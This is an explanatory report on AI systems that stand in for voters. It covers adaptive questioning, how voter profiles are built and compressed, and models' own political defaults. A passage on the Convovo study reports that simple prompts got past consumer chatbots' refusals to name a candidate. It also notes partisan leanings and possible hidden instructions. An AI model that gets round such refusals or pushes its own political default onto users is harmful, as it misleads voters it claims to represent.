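Suppose the system estimates a 50% chance that the housing voter will back the bond. It could ask whether she would accept a higher property tax to pay for housing. It estimates that she is equally likely to say yes or no, and that a yes would raise the chance to 90% and a no would lower it to 10%. Either answer would reduce the uncertainty about her vote from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the question would provide 0.53 bits of information. If it asked whether she likes living in the city, the answer might move the chance only to 60% or 40%, which would provide 0.03 bits.

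Wang and colleagues tested this on existing answers to American opinion surveys. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on some people's answers. For each new person, the model chose which of 20 questions to ask and predicted the answers to five others. Its predictions were more accurate with the questions it chose than with random ones. The advantage was about five times as large when the person held a view shared by fewer than 30% of respondents, which a guess based on party tends to miss.

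When an untrained version of the same model used the calculation to pick its questions in a game of Twenty Questions, its accuracy on hard targets was almost 15% lower than with random questions. The training mattered because the calculation identifies informative questions only if the model can predict well how people's answers go together. Today's chatbots are far more capable than that small model, but the Stanford students' complaint about clustered questions suggests that they don't choose questions well by default either.

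In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe a system that also decides when to stop asking questions. They tested it on 848 Americans and Britons who had taken part in the World Values Survey. It asked an average of about eight of the 131 available questions and kept 93.5% of the accuracy gain that came from using all of a person's answers. Standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale, kept at most 42%. But the full gain seems to have been only about three percentage points over asking nothing, since the two methods differed by 1.65 points. On a second dataset, covering medicine, science and general beliefs about the world, the two methods roughly tied.

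Both teams replayed old survey answers, so no respondent could get bored, misunderstand a follow-up or change their mind. Their systems had also learned from many people's answers to the same questions. Xu and colleagues add that survey answers are not behaviour, and that general values only modestly predict what people do.

### Live interviews

In one study of live interviews, adaptive questions got people to talk more but did not improve predictions about them. Deng and colleagues randomly assigned homeowners to one of two spoken interviews about windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them follow-up questions, while 154 answered fixed questions on the same platform. People in the adaptive interviews spoke for nearly twice as long and covered more themes. A model then predicted how each person would rate real advertisements and mailings. Its accuracy score was 0.743 with the adaptive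 interviews, 0.742 with the fixed ones, and about 0.73 with demographics alone.

As Deng and colleagues note, the two-hour interviews by Park and colleagues largely followed a script, and Park's study had no version without follow-up questions. The interviews' success therefore shows that a long interview can help, but not that adaptive questions were the reason.

Su and colleagues got a worse result with harder questions. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten core questions about their lives and outlook and three to five follow-ups. Each participant then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and the researchers had GPT-5 predict the choices.

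| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 40.0% |

For 26 of the participants, the researchers also compared the adaptive follow-ups with four fixed ones. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

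To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so GPT-5 had rarely overlooked a useful passage. In a separate check, Claude read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant material in about half the cases, but the option this material favoured was the person's actual choice only 35% of the time. Always predicting the most common answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases. A model from another company largely agreed with Claude's judgements, but no human checked them.

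Including the follow-ups did make GPT-5 better at guessing the participants' type on the Myers-Briggs personality test. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions. An hour-long interview with the housing voter could likewise confirm both of her attitudes without showing which one outweighs the other.

The AI representative could ask her about the trade-off directly, for example how much more property tax she would pay for 500 subsidised flats. Su and colleagues recommend questions that resemble the decision and ask about past behaviour instead of ideals. Their fixed follow-up questions already did this to some extent, by asking about a forced compromise or a broken rule, but accuracy didn't improve. They think the questions need to resemble the decision more closely, which nobody has yet tested on ballot measures.

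Su's sample was small and the dilemmas weren't political, so the result doesn't rule out useful interviews about a ballot. Still, the difference from the survey studies makes sense, because a system with thousands of people's answers to the same questions can learn which answers predict others, while a chatbot interviewing one voter about a new bond measure has no such data. A company that held many users' past votes could probably choose its questions much better.

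### When the voter has no settled view

Even a perfect interviewer can't report a view that the voter doesn't have. Converse (1964) gave the classic account of this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using surveys in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of their answers changed from one survey to the next with little pattern. Converse concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on some of these issues and answered more or less at random.

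Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in Converse's data to vague survey questions and answer options. Because of this vagueness, a person with a steady view may choose differently each time. Once Achen allowed for it, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared.

How well an AI representative can match people's votes depends on why their answers change. Suppose people asked the same yes/no question twice give the same answer 80% of the time. One possible explanation is that 60% of them have firm views and the rest flip a coin each time. Even the best possible representative would then match only 80% of recorded votes, because it can match only half of the coin-flippers' answers on average. Another possible explanation is that everyone has a firm view but gives the wrong answer 11% of the time because the question is unclear. A perfect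 representative would then match 89% of recorded votes. Clearer questions would raise the match rate in the second case but not in the first.

Repeating the question more times can distinguish the two cases. If each person answered it ten times, those with firm views would give the same answer about nine times, while the coin-flippers would split more evenly. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a similar study in which participants decided, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should get a kidney. It warns that developers usually ask people such questions only once, and that unstable answers could misalign the AI tools trained on them.

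The political scientist John Zaller offered an explanation between Converse's and Achen's. Zaller (2012), looking back on his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, lists "top-of-the-head attitudes" among its key ideas. In this account, people hold many considerations that pull in different directions, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. The housing voter has thoughts about both rents and her tax bill. She may support the bond if the interviewer has just asked about homelessness, and oppose it if the last question was about her property tax. The wording can have the same effect. "Borrow $200 million for subsidised flats" and "raise property tax to repay $200 million" both describe the measure accurately, but they bring different considerations to mind.

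An adaptive interview may make this worse. A fixed questionnaire gives everyone the same wording, and its designers can vary the order of the questions to see whether it matters. In an adaptive interview, each voter gets different questions, so it is hard to know what she would have said after another set. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had written a paragraph, and found that the two groups judged the test cases similarly. This is mildly reassuring, but the interviews lasted only five minutes, none of the topics was party-political, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in a comparison of groups.

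The Stanford students had this problem too. Hall and colleagues write that on many issues they weren't sure what they thought. Sometimes Claude put a principle into words that felt right, and at other times it seemed to be doing the thinking for them. These cases are hard to tell apart, because the fourth student recognised the principle about transparency as his own, but only after reading a fluent version of it. A better check would have been to record his votes on several disclosure proposals before showing him the principle, and then see whether it predicted them.

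A representative could run a simple check by asking the most important question twice, on different days and with different wording. If the housing voter supports the bond when she hears about flats and opposes it when she hears about tax, the representative should record both answers and tell her that they conflict. If it keeps only one answer, its recommendation will depend on how that version of the question was worded.

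## Turning answers into a profile that predicts new judgements

The housing voter can answer twenty questions and still find a measure on her ballot that none of them covered. The model then has to predict her judgement from her profile. The prediction can be wrong because the profile left out something she said, or because nothing she said settles the matter and the model guesses badly.

### What each format leaves out

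| Format | What is lost | Can she read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured answers, such as a list of yes/no votes | Her reasons, her exceptions and how strongly she feels | Yes, though a long list is tedious to check |
| Interview transcript | Little of what she said, but the passage that matters may be buried | In principle, but few people would |
| Free-text constitution, a statement of her principles | The particular cases behind each principle | Yes |
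| Short value summary | Details, and views that don't fit the general picture | Yes, in a minute |
| Fine-tuned weights | Nobody can say | No |

The reasons behind a person's answers seem worth keeping in the profile. In *PrimeX* (2025), a study of Americans' opinions, models were better at predicting opinions they hadn't seen when the profile included people's explanations of their earlier answers and their general beliefs about the world.

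Somebody has to decide what goes into a written profile. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI representatives deliberate for their users. Each representative interviews its user and records whatever it considers worth keeping in a free-text "memory". It uses the same memory in every deliberation, so it has to choose what to keep before it knows the topic. Users can also let it join new deliberations by itself, which it does only when it judges its memory sufficient. If it left out the voter's remark about taxes, it cannot tell that its memory of her is incomplete.

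One way around this is to keep all of the person's answers and look up the relevant ones for each new question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares plain summaries with summaries supplemented by the person's most relevant earlier answers, which a program finds by similar wording or similar meaning. For the housing bond, such a search should bring up how she voted on the library tax. A search by wording alone might miss that vote if the old question used "levy" and the new one uses "bond".

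Fine-tuning stores information in the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer could in principle fine-tune a model on one person's record, but the Brazilian and Chinese studies described below used training data from many people. The weights then hold what the model learned about people in general, so the prompt still has to describe the individual.

A profile can also be a short list of numbers. Xu and colleagues, whose question-choosing system stopped after about eight questions, compress a person's survey answers into 32 numbers and use them to shift the internal activity of a small language model, Llama 3 8B. On the World Values Survey, this method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than putting the same answers in the prompt, but only 0.3 points more accurate on questions that divided people. A voter couldn't tell what the 32 numbers mean.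 The researchers found that the main direction in which the numbers shifted the model matched a recognisable scale of values, but a voter would need far more detail to correct a mistake about taxes.

### How much a summary keeps

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information about a person's ratings is lost in a written summary of their values. Using datasets of people's opinions and ratings of texts, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write each person's summary from some of that person's ratings. A smaller model, trained on other people's data, then predicted the remaining ratings. The researchers compared its predictions when it was given the summary, the ratings used to write it, demographics or no information about the person.

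Their measure is how much each kind of profile reduces the model's uncertainty. If $H_0$ is its average uncertainty about an answer when it knows nothing about the person, the share of useful information that the summary keeps is

$$\frac{H_0-H_{\text{summary}}}{H_0-H_{\text{examples}}}$$

The summaries kept more than 70% of the reduction in uncertainty on all four large datasets. A 30% loss may lower agreement with the voter by only about 5 percentage points. Suppose a voter's past votes let a model predict her next yes/no vote correctly 80% of the time, and its confidence matches its accuracy. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28. A summary that keeps 70% of this reduction leaves 0.81 bits, equivalent to being right about 75% of the time.

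But in the dataset closest to voting, an American opinion survey, demographics, which included political affiliation, predicted people's answers better than the value summaries did. When the researchers sorted respondents into just two groups and gave everyone in a group the same summary, they kept 51% of the useful information. Eight shared summaries did roughly as well as individual ones. One group consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives.

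On political questions, much of the information in a summary is the person's political camp, which a voter could convey by writing "liberal Democrat". The summary is most likely to leave out how she differs from other liberal Democrats, such as her dislike of new taxes.

Later studies differ on how much is lost in compression. Park and colleagues lost little when they summarised their interviews. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes cutting each Columbia record from about 30,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words) to 3,000, partly by replacing whole personality questionnaires with a score and a percentile. Peng and colleagues found that this version did about as well as the full record in their new studies. But according to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), it did worse than the full record on the questions that the Columbia group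 had originally held back.

A well-organised profile can predict a person's answers more accurately than the full transcript. *Structuring Survey Histories* divides each profile into the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. These profiles were modestly more accurate than the transcript when the model could draw inferences while filling them in. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used an automated search to find what a profile should contain and how the model should use it. With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, their profile raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of a survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. Larger models using the full transcript were not significantly more accurate.

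These gains are modest, and none of the tests used ballot measures. But the results suggest that selecting the right text for a profile is often more useful than adding more text.

A readable summary lets the voter spot errors. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several values could explain the same ratings, and the model may pick one arbitrarily. If the summary says "distrusts public spending" when the voter only dislikes property taxes, she can change it.

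But she may also approve a summary that doesn't help predict her judgements. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tested summaries of people's choices about films and moral dilemmas, and participants preferred some summaries that did not improve predictions of their other choices.

People are also poor judges of which kind of profile represents them best. In an economics experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that read a person's written instructions with one that saw the person's past choices. The agent that saw past choices did at least as well for about three-quarters of people. Those who chose the agent with written instructions, on average, mistakenly believed it was the better one. This is a reason for an AI representative to keep a voter's past votes in her profile, even when she would rather describe her views in writing.

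### Predicting a view she never stated

*Bayes' rule* describes how learning one fact about a person should change a prediction about something still unknown. Suppose there are only two kinds of liberal. Reform liberals make up 30% of liberals, and 80% of them support charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Union liberals make up the other 70%, and 20% of them support charter schools.

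A voter says she is a liberal. This fits both kinds equally well, so it does nothing to separate them, and her predicted support for charter schools is

$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$$

A representative with nothing else to go on would predict a no.

Now she names her favourite political writer. Suppose 60% of reform liberals would name this writer, but only 5% of union liberals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a reform liberal is

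$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.05}=\frac{0.18}{0.215}\approx0.84$$

Her predicted support is now 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.70. The name of one writer has changed the prediction from no to yes, although she has never mentioned schools.

The example also shows how such inferences go wrong:

- However many hints of this kind the model collects, the prediction can't rise above 0.80, because a fifth of reform liberals oppose charter schools. To find out whether she is one of them, somebody has to ask her about schools.
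- If she names another writer with exactly the same readers, she has told the model nothing new. A model that treats the two names as independent evidence will raise its prediction to 0.79 when it should stay at 0.70.
- If the system asked for her favourite writers and she left this one out, her predicted support should fall to 0.29. If nobody asked, it should stay at 0.38. A profile that lists only the writers she likes doesn't show which of these happened.

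A language model has learned from its training text which views tend to go together. It doesn't write out this calculation, and nobody can look up the percentages it has in effect assumed.

### Scott Alexander's ballot

The blogger Scott Alexander tried a profile of this kind for his own ballot and described the results in *Use AI This Election* (May 2026). He told Claude that he was a "centrist liberal abundance YIMBY". Abundance is a movement to make it easier to build things, and YIMBYs want more housing in their own neighbourhoods. He named Kelsey Piper, Matt Yglesias and Ezra Klein as his favourite political writers, and said he was wary of government overreach but wanted to help people where there were effective ways to do it. Then he asked for information and advice on each race in California's June primary.

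The prompt contained nothing about schools, so when Alexander asked about the race for state superintendent, Claude constructed what it called "the Kelsey Piper view". According to Claude, Piper wants schools to teach reading through phonics, supports standardised tests, is open to charter schools, and is sceptical of teachers' unions when they block reform. Claude compared eight candidates against these positions and recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had co-written a law to fund phonics-based teaching. Alexander voted for Joshua Newman, with Muratsuchi a close second choice.

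In the charter school example, the writer's name only helped to estimate what kind of liberal the voter was. Claude went further here and judged the candidates by Piper's own opinions. But people disagree with writers they admire, and any mistake Claude made about Piper would have become a mistake about Alexander.

Alexander graded Claude on ten difficult races in which he had started out undecided. He gave an A when Claude recommended the candidate he eventually voted for, a B when it recommended his second choice in a large field, and a C when he could follow its reasoning but disagreed. He would have given an F if it had recommended a candidate he hated. Claude got five As, three Bs and two Cs.

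Counting only the As, the agreement rate was 50%. That is a better result than 50% on yes/no questions, because a random pick among eight candidates would be right one time in eight. But Alexander voted and graded after reading Claude's advice, which he says was crucial in deciding what to research further. Some of the As may therefore reflect Claude's influence on him, particularly as he chose races where he hadn't made up his mind. Even so, he voted for someone other than Claude's pick in half of the races. He also calls the test informal, with no strict controls.

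His explanations of the failures are more useful than the score:

- Claude gave too much weight to abundance and housing, and treated him almost as a single-issue voter, because those were the main interests he had stated. He plans to put them lower in the prompt, below the list of writers.
- It guessed, probably from the word "liberal", that he leans Democratic. This was correct, but Claude then steered too far away from Republican candidates. Next time he might tell it to cross party lines when there is a good enough reason.
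- In important races, he votes for candidates who can win, but where little is at stake he likes to make a fun or idealistic choice. He hadn't told Claude this, and it tended to ignore candidates with no chance.

The last failure is the hardest to prevent, because a profile could contain all his political opinions and still not mention how he uses his vote.

Finally, Alexander asked Claude whom it would recommend if it knew nothing about him. It proposed four changes, and he preferred three of them to the original advice. The profile seems to have made the recommendations worse in those three races, but he suspected that Claude had taken the question as permission to make more emotional judgements, so removing the profile may not have been the only cause.

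### The Brazilian study

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes a study that tested a much less detailed profile on more people. The study first appeared in 2024 as a paper by Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo. It used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 volunteers repeatedly chose which of two policies they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The volunteers made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each.

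The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on facts such as their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts. They were given none of those people's earlier choices, so each profile was little more than a set of demographic and political labels. Llama 2 7B was the most accurate, predicting 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

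The study compared the models with a party-line rule, under which left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. It made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of model, volunteers' political side (left or right) and the programme from which they chose policies. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of them. The three exceptions all involved left-wing volunteers choosing policies from Bolsonaro's programme.

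When both policies came from the same candidate's programme, the party-line rule made no prediction, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time. They had therefore learned something besides party loyalty, though not necessarily anything about individuals. If most volunteers prefer clean energy to a new road, a model can learn this and predict that everyone will choose clean energy. The models did estimate popularity well. A sample of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%.

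The models were also less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one, even when the researchers balanced the training data.

The study used Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B. All six were released by 2024 and are far less capable than today's chatbots, so the percentages don't show how well a current model would do with the same labels. But even a better model couldn't use the labels to distinguish between two people with the same age, sex, education, location and politics.

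### Predicting from interviews

An interview can distinguish between such people. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an AI system interviewed 90 Americans by voice for about 45 minutes each. GPT-4.1 used the transcripts to estimate each person's support, from 0 to 100, for three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and having companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants. The participants voted on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

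When the researchers reduced both the estimates and the votes to yes or no, the two matched 82% of the time on average. The correlation between the estimates and the votes averaged 0.72. The Columbia twins achieved only 0.2 with more than 500 answers per person, so GPT-4.1 was good at telling people apart.

But the interview had covered the same three subjects. For example, the interviewer asked how people felt about companies that prioritise local over foreign applicants, and one proposal was that companies should do so. The model still had to predict whether somebody who wants a higher minimum wage would go as far as $30, but it rarely had to predict a view on a subject the interview hadn't covered. The 82% therefore shows how well a representative can predict judgements after asking about a measure's topic, not how well it would fill the gaps in a general profile.

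Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing tested something closer to a general profile in *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). They held two-hour interviews with 92 residents of one urban community, who told their life stories, including their upbringing, work, family and values. The residents also answered 50 multiple-choice questions on local matters, such as parking, volunteering and how neighbours should share the cost of a new lift. For the main test, the researchers kept the 60 residents with the most complete and unambiguous answers, which may have made the task easier.

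Eighteen models received different combinations of a resident's life story and up to ten of the resident's other answers. Adding the life story raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points when the model otherwise had only the question, and by 3.1 points when it already had some of the resident's answers. The first two answers helped most, and going from eight to ten added only about one point. Including the whole life story was safer than including only one part, since a few models did worse with a single part than with no information about the resident.

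The best result from prompting was 49.7%, from the Chinese model GLM-5, while GPT-5 reached 47.7%. A small model fine-tuned on residents' life stories and answers reached 51.6%, at about a sixteenth of GLM-5's cost. But a version that had learned to rely on a resident's other answers scored 46.5% when it got only the life story, below the 50.1% of a version trained without life stories or other answers.

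The three studies' scores cannot be compared directly because their questions had different numbers of possible answers. The last column shows where each score falls between random guessing and a perfect score.

| People | What the model knew about the person | Possible answers | Random guessing | Best result | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian volunteers | Demographics and political orientation | 2 | 50% | 76.7% | 53% |
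| US workers | Interview on the same subjects | 6, reduced to 2 | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Beijing residents | Life story and up to ten other answers | Several | about 21% | 51.6% | 39% |

Even the adjusted figures can only be compared loosely. The American study counted a prediction of mild support as correct for somebody who strongly agreed, while the Beijing study required the exact answer, so a near miss on a question with graded options counted as an error. Some of the Beijing questions also asked about facts, such as whether the resident's building has a lift, which have little to do with political judgement. In all three studies, guessing the most common answer would probably have done better than guessing at random.

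The ranking is still plausible. Asking about the subject of the proposal worked best, as the earlier comparison between the Columbia and Park studies would suggest. A life story helped, but Chen and colleagues point out that two residents of the same age can draw opposite conclusions about paying for a lift. One may have shared costs with neighbours all her life, while the other has always paid alone. If the life story leaves this out, more detail about jobs and marriages won't show which conclusion each resident would draw.

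### What a yes or no leaves out

A profile of yes/no answers can be correct on every issue and still fit two very different people. Suppose two voters both say yes to more housing and no to higher taxes. One would accept $200 a year in extra tax if it paid for enough flats. The other would give up the housing to avoid any tax increase. Their profiles are identical, but they would vote differently on a bond that paid for those flats by raising taxes $200 a year.

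The answers leave out how strongly each voter feels, what she would trade for what, and where her limits are. *Training AI to Govern for Us* also describes a second experiment in the Stanford class, in which agents needed this information. After the agents had matched 62% of their students' votes in the first test, the instructors placed them in a simulated legislature to vote on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes, and it could also sell its own votes and make public statements. The program enforced any deal an agent accepted. The students could read their agents' reasoning but couldn't intervene.

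One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the two that mattered more to him. The student said this trade matched his preferences better than any other part of the session. The agent had not been told to trade this way, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been a fluke.

Other students fared worse. One watched her agent change sides on the proposal she cared about most, without a clear justification. She suspected it gave way under pressure because she had told it what she believed but not how much she cared. Another student's agent voted against her views on all three proposals and didn't explain why. Many agents also paid for the votes of agents already on their side.

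Hall and colleagues conclude that almost none of the agents had information about what their students would fight for, trade away or refuse under any pressure. But ordinary prediction errors could account for some of the failures. An agent that matches 62% of its student's votes will get three votes in a row wrong about 5.5% of the time, if its errors are independent. Among thirty agents, we would expect one or two to do so even without any bargaining.

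The agents also ran on a small model, the tokens were worth nothing outside the game, and the class ran the session only once. An agent with a perfect profile might have bargained as badly. To test this, the instructors could give half the agents a ranking of the three proposals by importance and a list of votes they must never sell, then compare how often each half abandons its students' main concerns.

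## The model's own opinions, and whether it should use them

When the housing voter's profile doesn't determine how she would vote, the model may use its own position on the issue, the model default. Usually nobody intends this, but some designers want a representative to use its own judgement because it has read the measure and she hasn't.

### How the default fills a gap

One way to picture this is as a weighted average of her views and the model's. Let $s$ be the support for the bond that her own statements imply, $d$ the model default, $n$ the number of relevant statements in her profile, and $k$ the number of statements that the default is worth:

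$$\text{predicted support} = \frac{n s + k d}{n+k}$$

Suppose her statements imply support of 0.9, the default is 0.3 and $k$ is 4.

| Relevant statements | Predicted support | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | No |
| 1 | 0.42 | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | Could go either way |
| 4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 16 | 0.78 | Yes |

Subtracting $s$ from the prediction gives the error:

$$\frac{k(d-s)}{n+k}$$

The error grows with the distance between the voter's view and the model's default. A voter whose real support is 0.9 needs 44 relevant statements to bring the prediction within 0.05 of that figure, while a voter at 0.4 needs only four. People who disagree with the model therefore have to explain themselves at much greater length to be represented as well as people who agree with it.

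This formula is only an aid to thought. Statisticians use it to combine a small sample with a prior guess, but a language model doesn't calculate it, and no study here measures $k$ for a chatbot. Statements also differ in weight. The voter's remark about taxes is better evidence of their view on a bond than ten remarks about schools would be, and one clear position can outweigh any default, as it often did when Miyazaki and Hall tested chatbots with invented Japanese voters.

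### An empty profile

If a model has none of a person's statements, its recommendation can reflect only its default. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, came close to testing this in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the studio asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It used the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products. The prompt didn't describe the voter, and it ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

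SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. Picking parties at random in those proportions would produce agreement about as often, in 0.08 × 0.97 + 0.92 × 0.03 = 10.5% of races. The candidates did have some effect on Grok's answers, since it was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

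Models with opposite political defaults can represent voters equally badly. If voters split evenly between the two parties, a model that always recommends Democrats matches half of them, and so does one that always recommends Republicans.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI said the test therefore didn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. The refusals fit the companies' published policies. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, report that OpenAI wants its models to avoid political bias and that Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions, though they didn't test how well these policies work. But developers building an AI representative on these models would normally use the API, so the forced answers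 matter more here than the app's refusals.

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search off and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three races. GPT's leaning therefore seems to come mostly from its training, and Grok's from what it looked up. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide had appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. Grok had also searched more often for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT had searched more for healthcare and abortion. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so hidden instructions may have affected its answers too.

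A model's default can therefore come from training, hidden instructions or search results, and a developer can change any of these between elections. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing among the major models released by late summer 2025. The study measured how people perceived the answers, so it doesn't prove that Grok's political leaning has since reversed. Still, a voter whose profile contains little information could get a different recommendation after an update, even though nothing about her had changed.

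### One line about the voter

Many people at least tell the chatbot what worries them. In January 2026, researchers in Spain tested how five chatbots answer questions such as "Which party should I vote for if my main concern is housing?" They asked each chatbot 61 questions in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,220 queries. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?*, an account by the university where two of the three researchers work, reports that ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%. Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot declined more than 90% of the time.

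The Socialist party, PSOE, received the most recommendations on every platform and in every language. The conservative People's Party was almost always mentioned but was recommended far less often, and the right-wing party Vox always received less than 6% of recommendations.

A voter who names housing as her main concern hasn't said what she wants done about it. She might want rent caps or fewer rules for builders, and those wishes lead to different parties. Her profile doesn't include that preference, so the chatbot must choose a party on some other basis. That basis could be a left-wing bias, but the chatbot may instead favour prominent parties, and PSOE led the government at the time. The study was also still awaiting publication.

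The chatbot also brought up the Catalan parties ERC and Junts more often when asked in Catalan, and the Basque parties EH Bildu and PNV more often when asked in Basque. This is reasonable if the user lives where those parties stand for election, but it means the chatbot has guessed part of the user's profile from language alone.

A chatbot that remembers past conversations should have more information about its user. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton tested whether ChatGPT uses that information. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 160 users in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). Memory moved the answers towards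 the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on that scale. When users named one priority and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users a week after the election, this time asking ChatGPT whom the users *should have* voted for. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of the 34 came with memory on and half with memory off. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense made ChatGPT more likely to name a candidate, and they call both sets of results preliminary. But the even split suggests that ChatGPT's memory of the user had little effect on its recommendations.

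A one-sentence self-description can be enough for a model to recommend the party a voter leans towards, if it states the voter's political leaning. AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* reports a test in which 12 models advised invented voters who described themselves in one sentence, for example as "socially and economically liberal". The models could answer only "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you". They declined in 51% of 1,440 answers, but all 700 recommendations matched the voter's leaning. Even a model with a strong default didn't recommend the Democrats to a conservative.

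Every recommendation was correct, which is reassuring about party choice, but the task was easy because the sentence describing the voter nearly named the party. Knowing that someone is liberal doesn't settle how they would vote on a bond that raises property tax. A model can also show a leaning by giving recommendations more often to voters on one side. The test had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning voters, yet all ten of Gemini 3 Flash's recommendations were for Democrats. Mistral Large 3 recommended Democrats in 31% of its answers and Republicans in 17%, while Qwen 3 14B recommended Democrats in 32% and Republicans in 39%.

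### Which voters the model misjudges

When a profile contains a label such as sex or race, the model may fill the gaps with a stereotype of that group instead of its own opinion. Qi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict the presidential votes of real survey respondents. To isolate this effect, they gave Claude only one label. It gave the same answer for each group all 20 times, predicting that all men would vote for one party and all women for the other. Their figures imply that the women in the 2020 sample were only about 5.5 percentage points more Democratic than the men.

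Even with the full profile, Claude's predictions put men and women about 20 points apart. The table shows the gap between each group's predicted and self-reported Democratic shares.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 points | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also overestimated how Republican men and less-educated voters were in all three elections. Errors by race were less consistent.

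Qi and colleagues propose choosing more carefully what goes into the profile. When they left out sex, Claude's largest error for either sex fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points. Leaving out education cut the largest error for any education group from 10.9 to 3.9 points. But when they left out race, the predicted Democratic share among Black voters went from within a point of the true figure to 18.5 points below it. This is probably because race is a much better predictor of how Americans vote than sex is, while Claude treats both as strong evidence. Leaving out education made no significant difference for Llama, so developers would have to test each model separately.

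The researchers tried to make the model fairer by telling it to avoid "systematically under-representing" the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, but this didn't work. For 2020, Claude's error for the small group of Native Americans grew from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The instruction implies that members of a group want the same thing, and Claude seems to have applied that idea.

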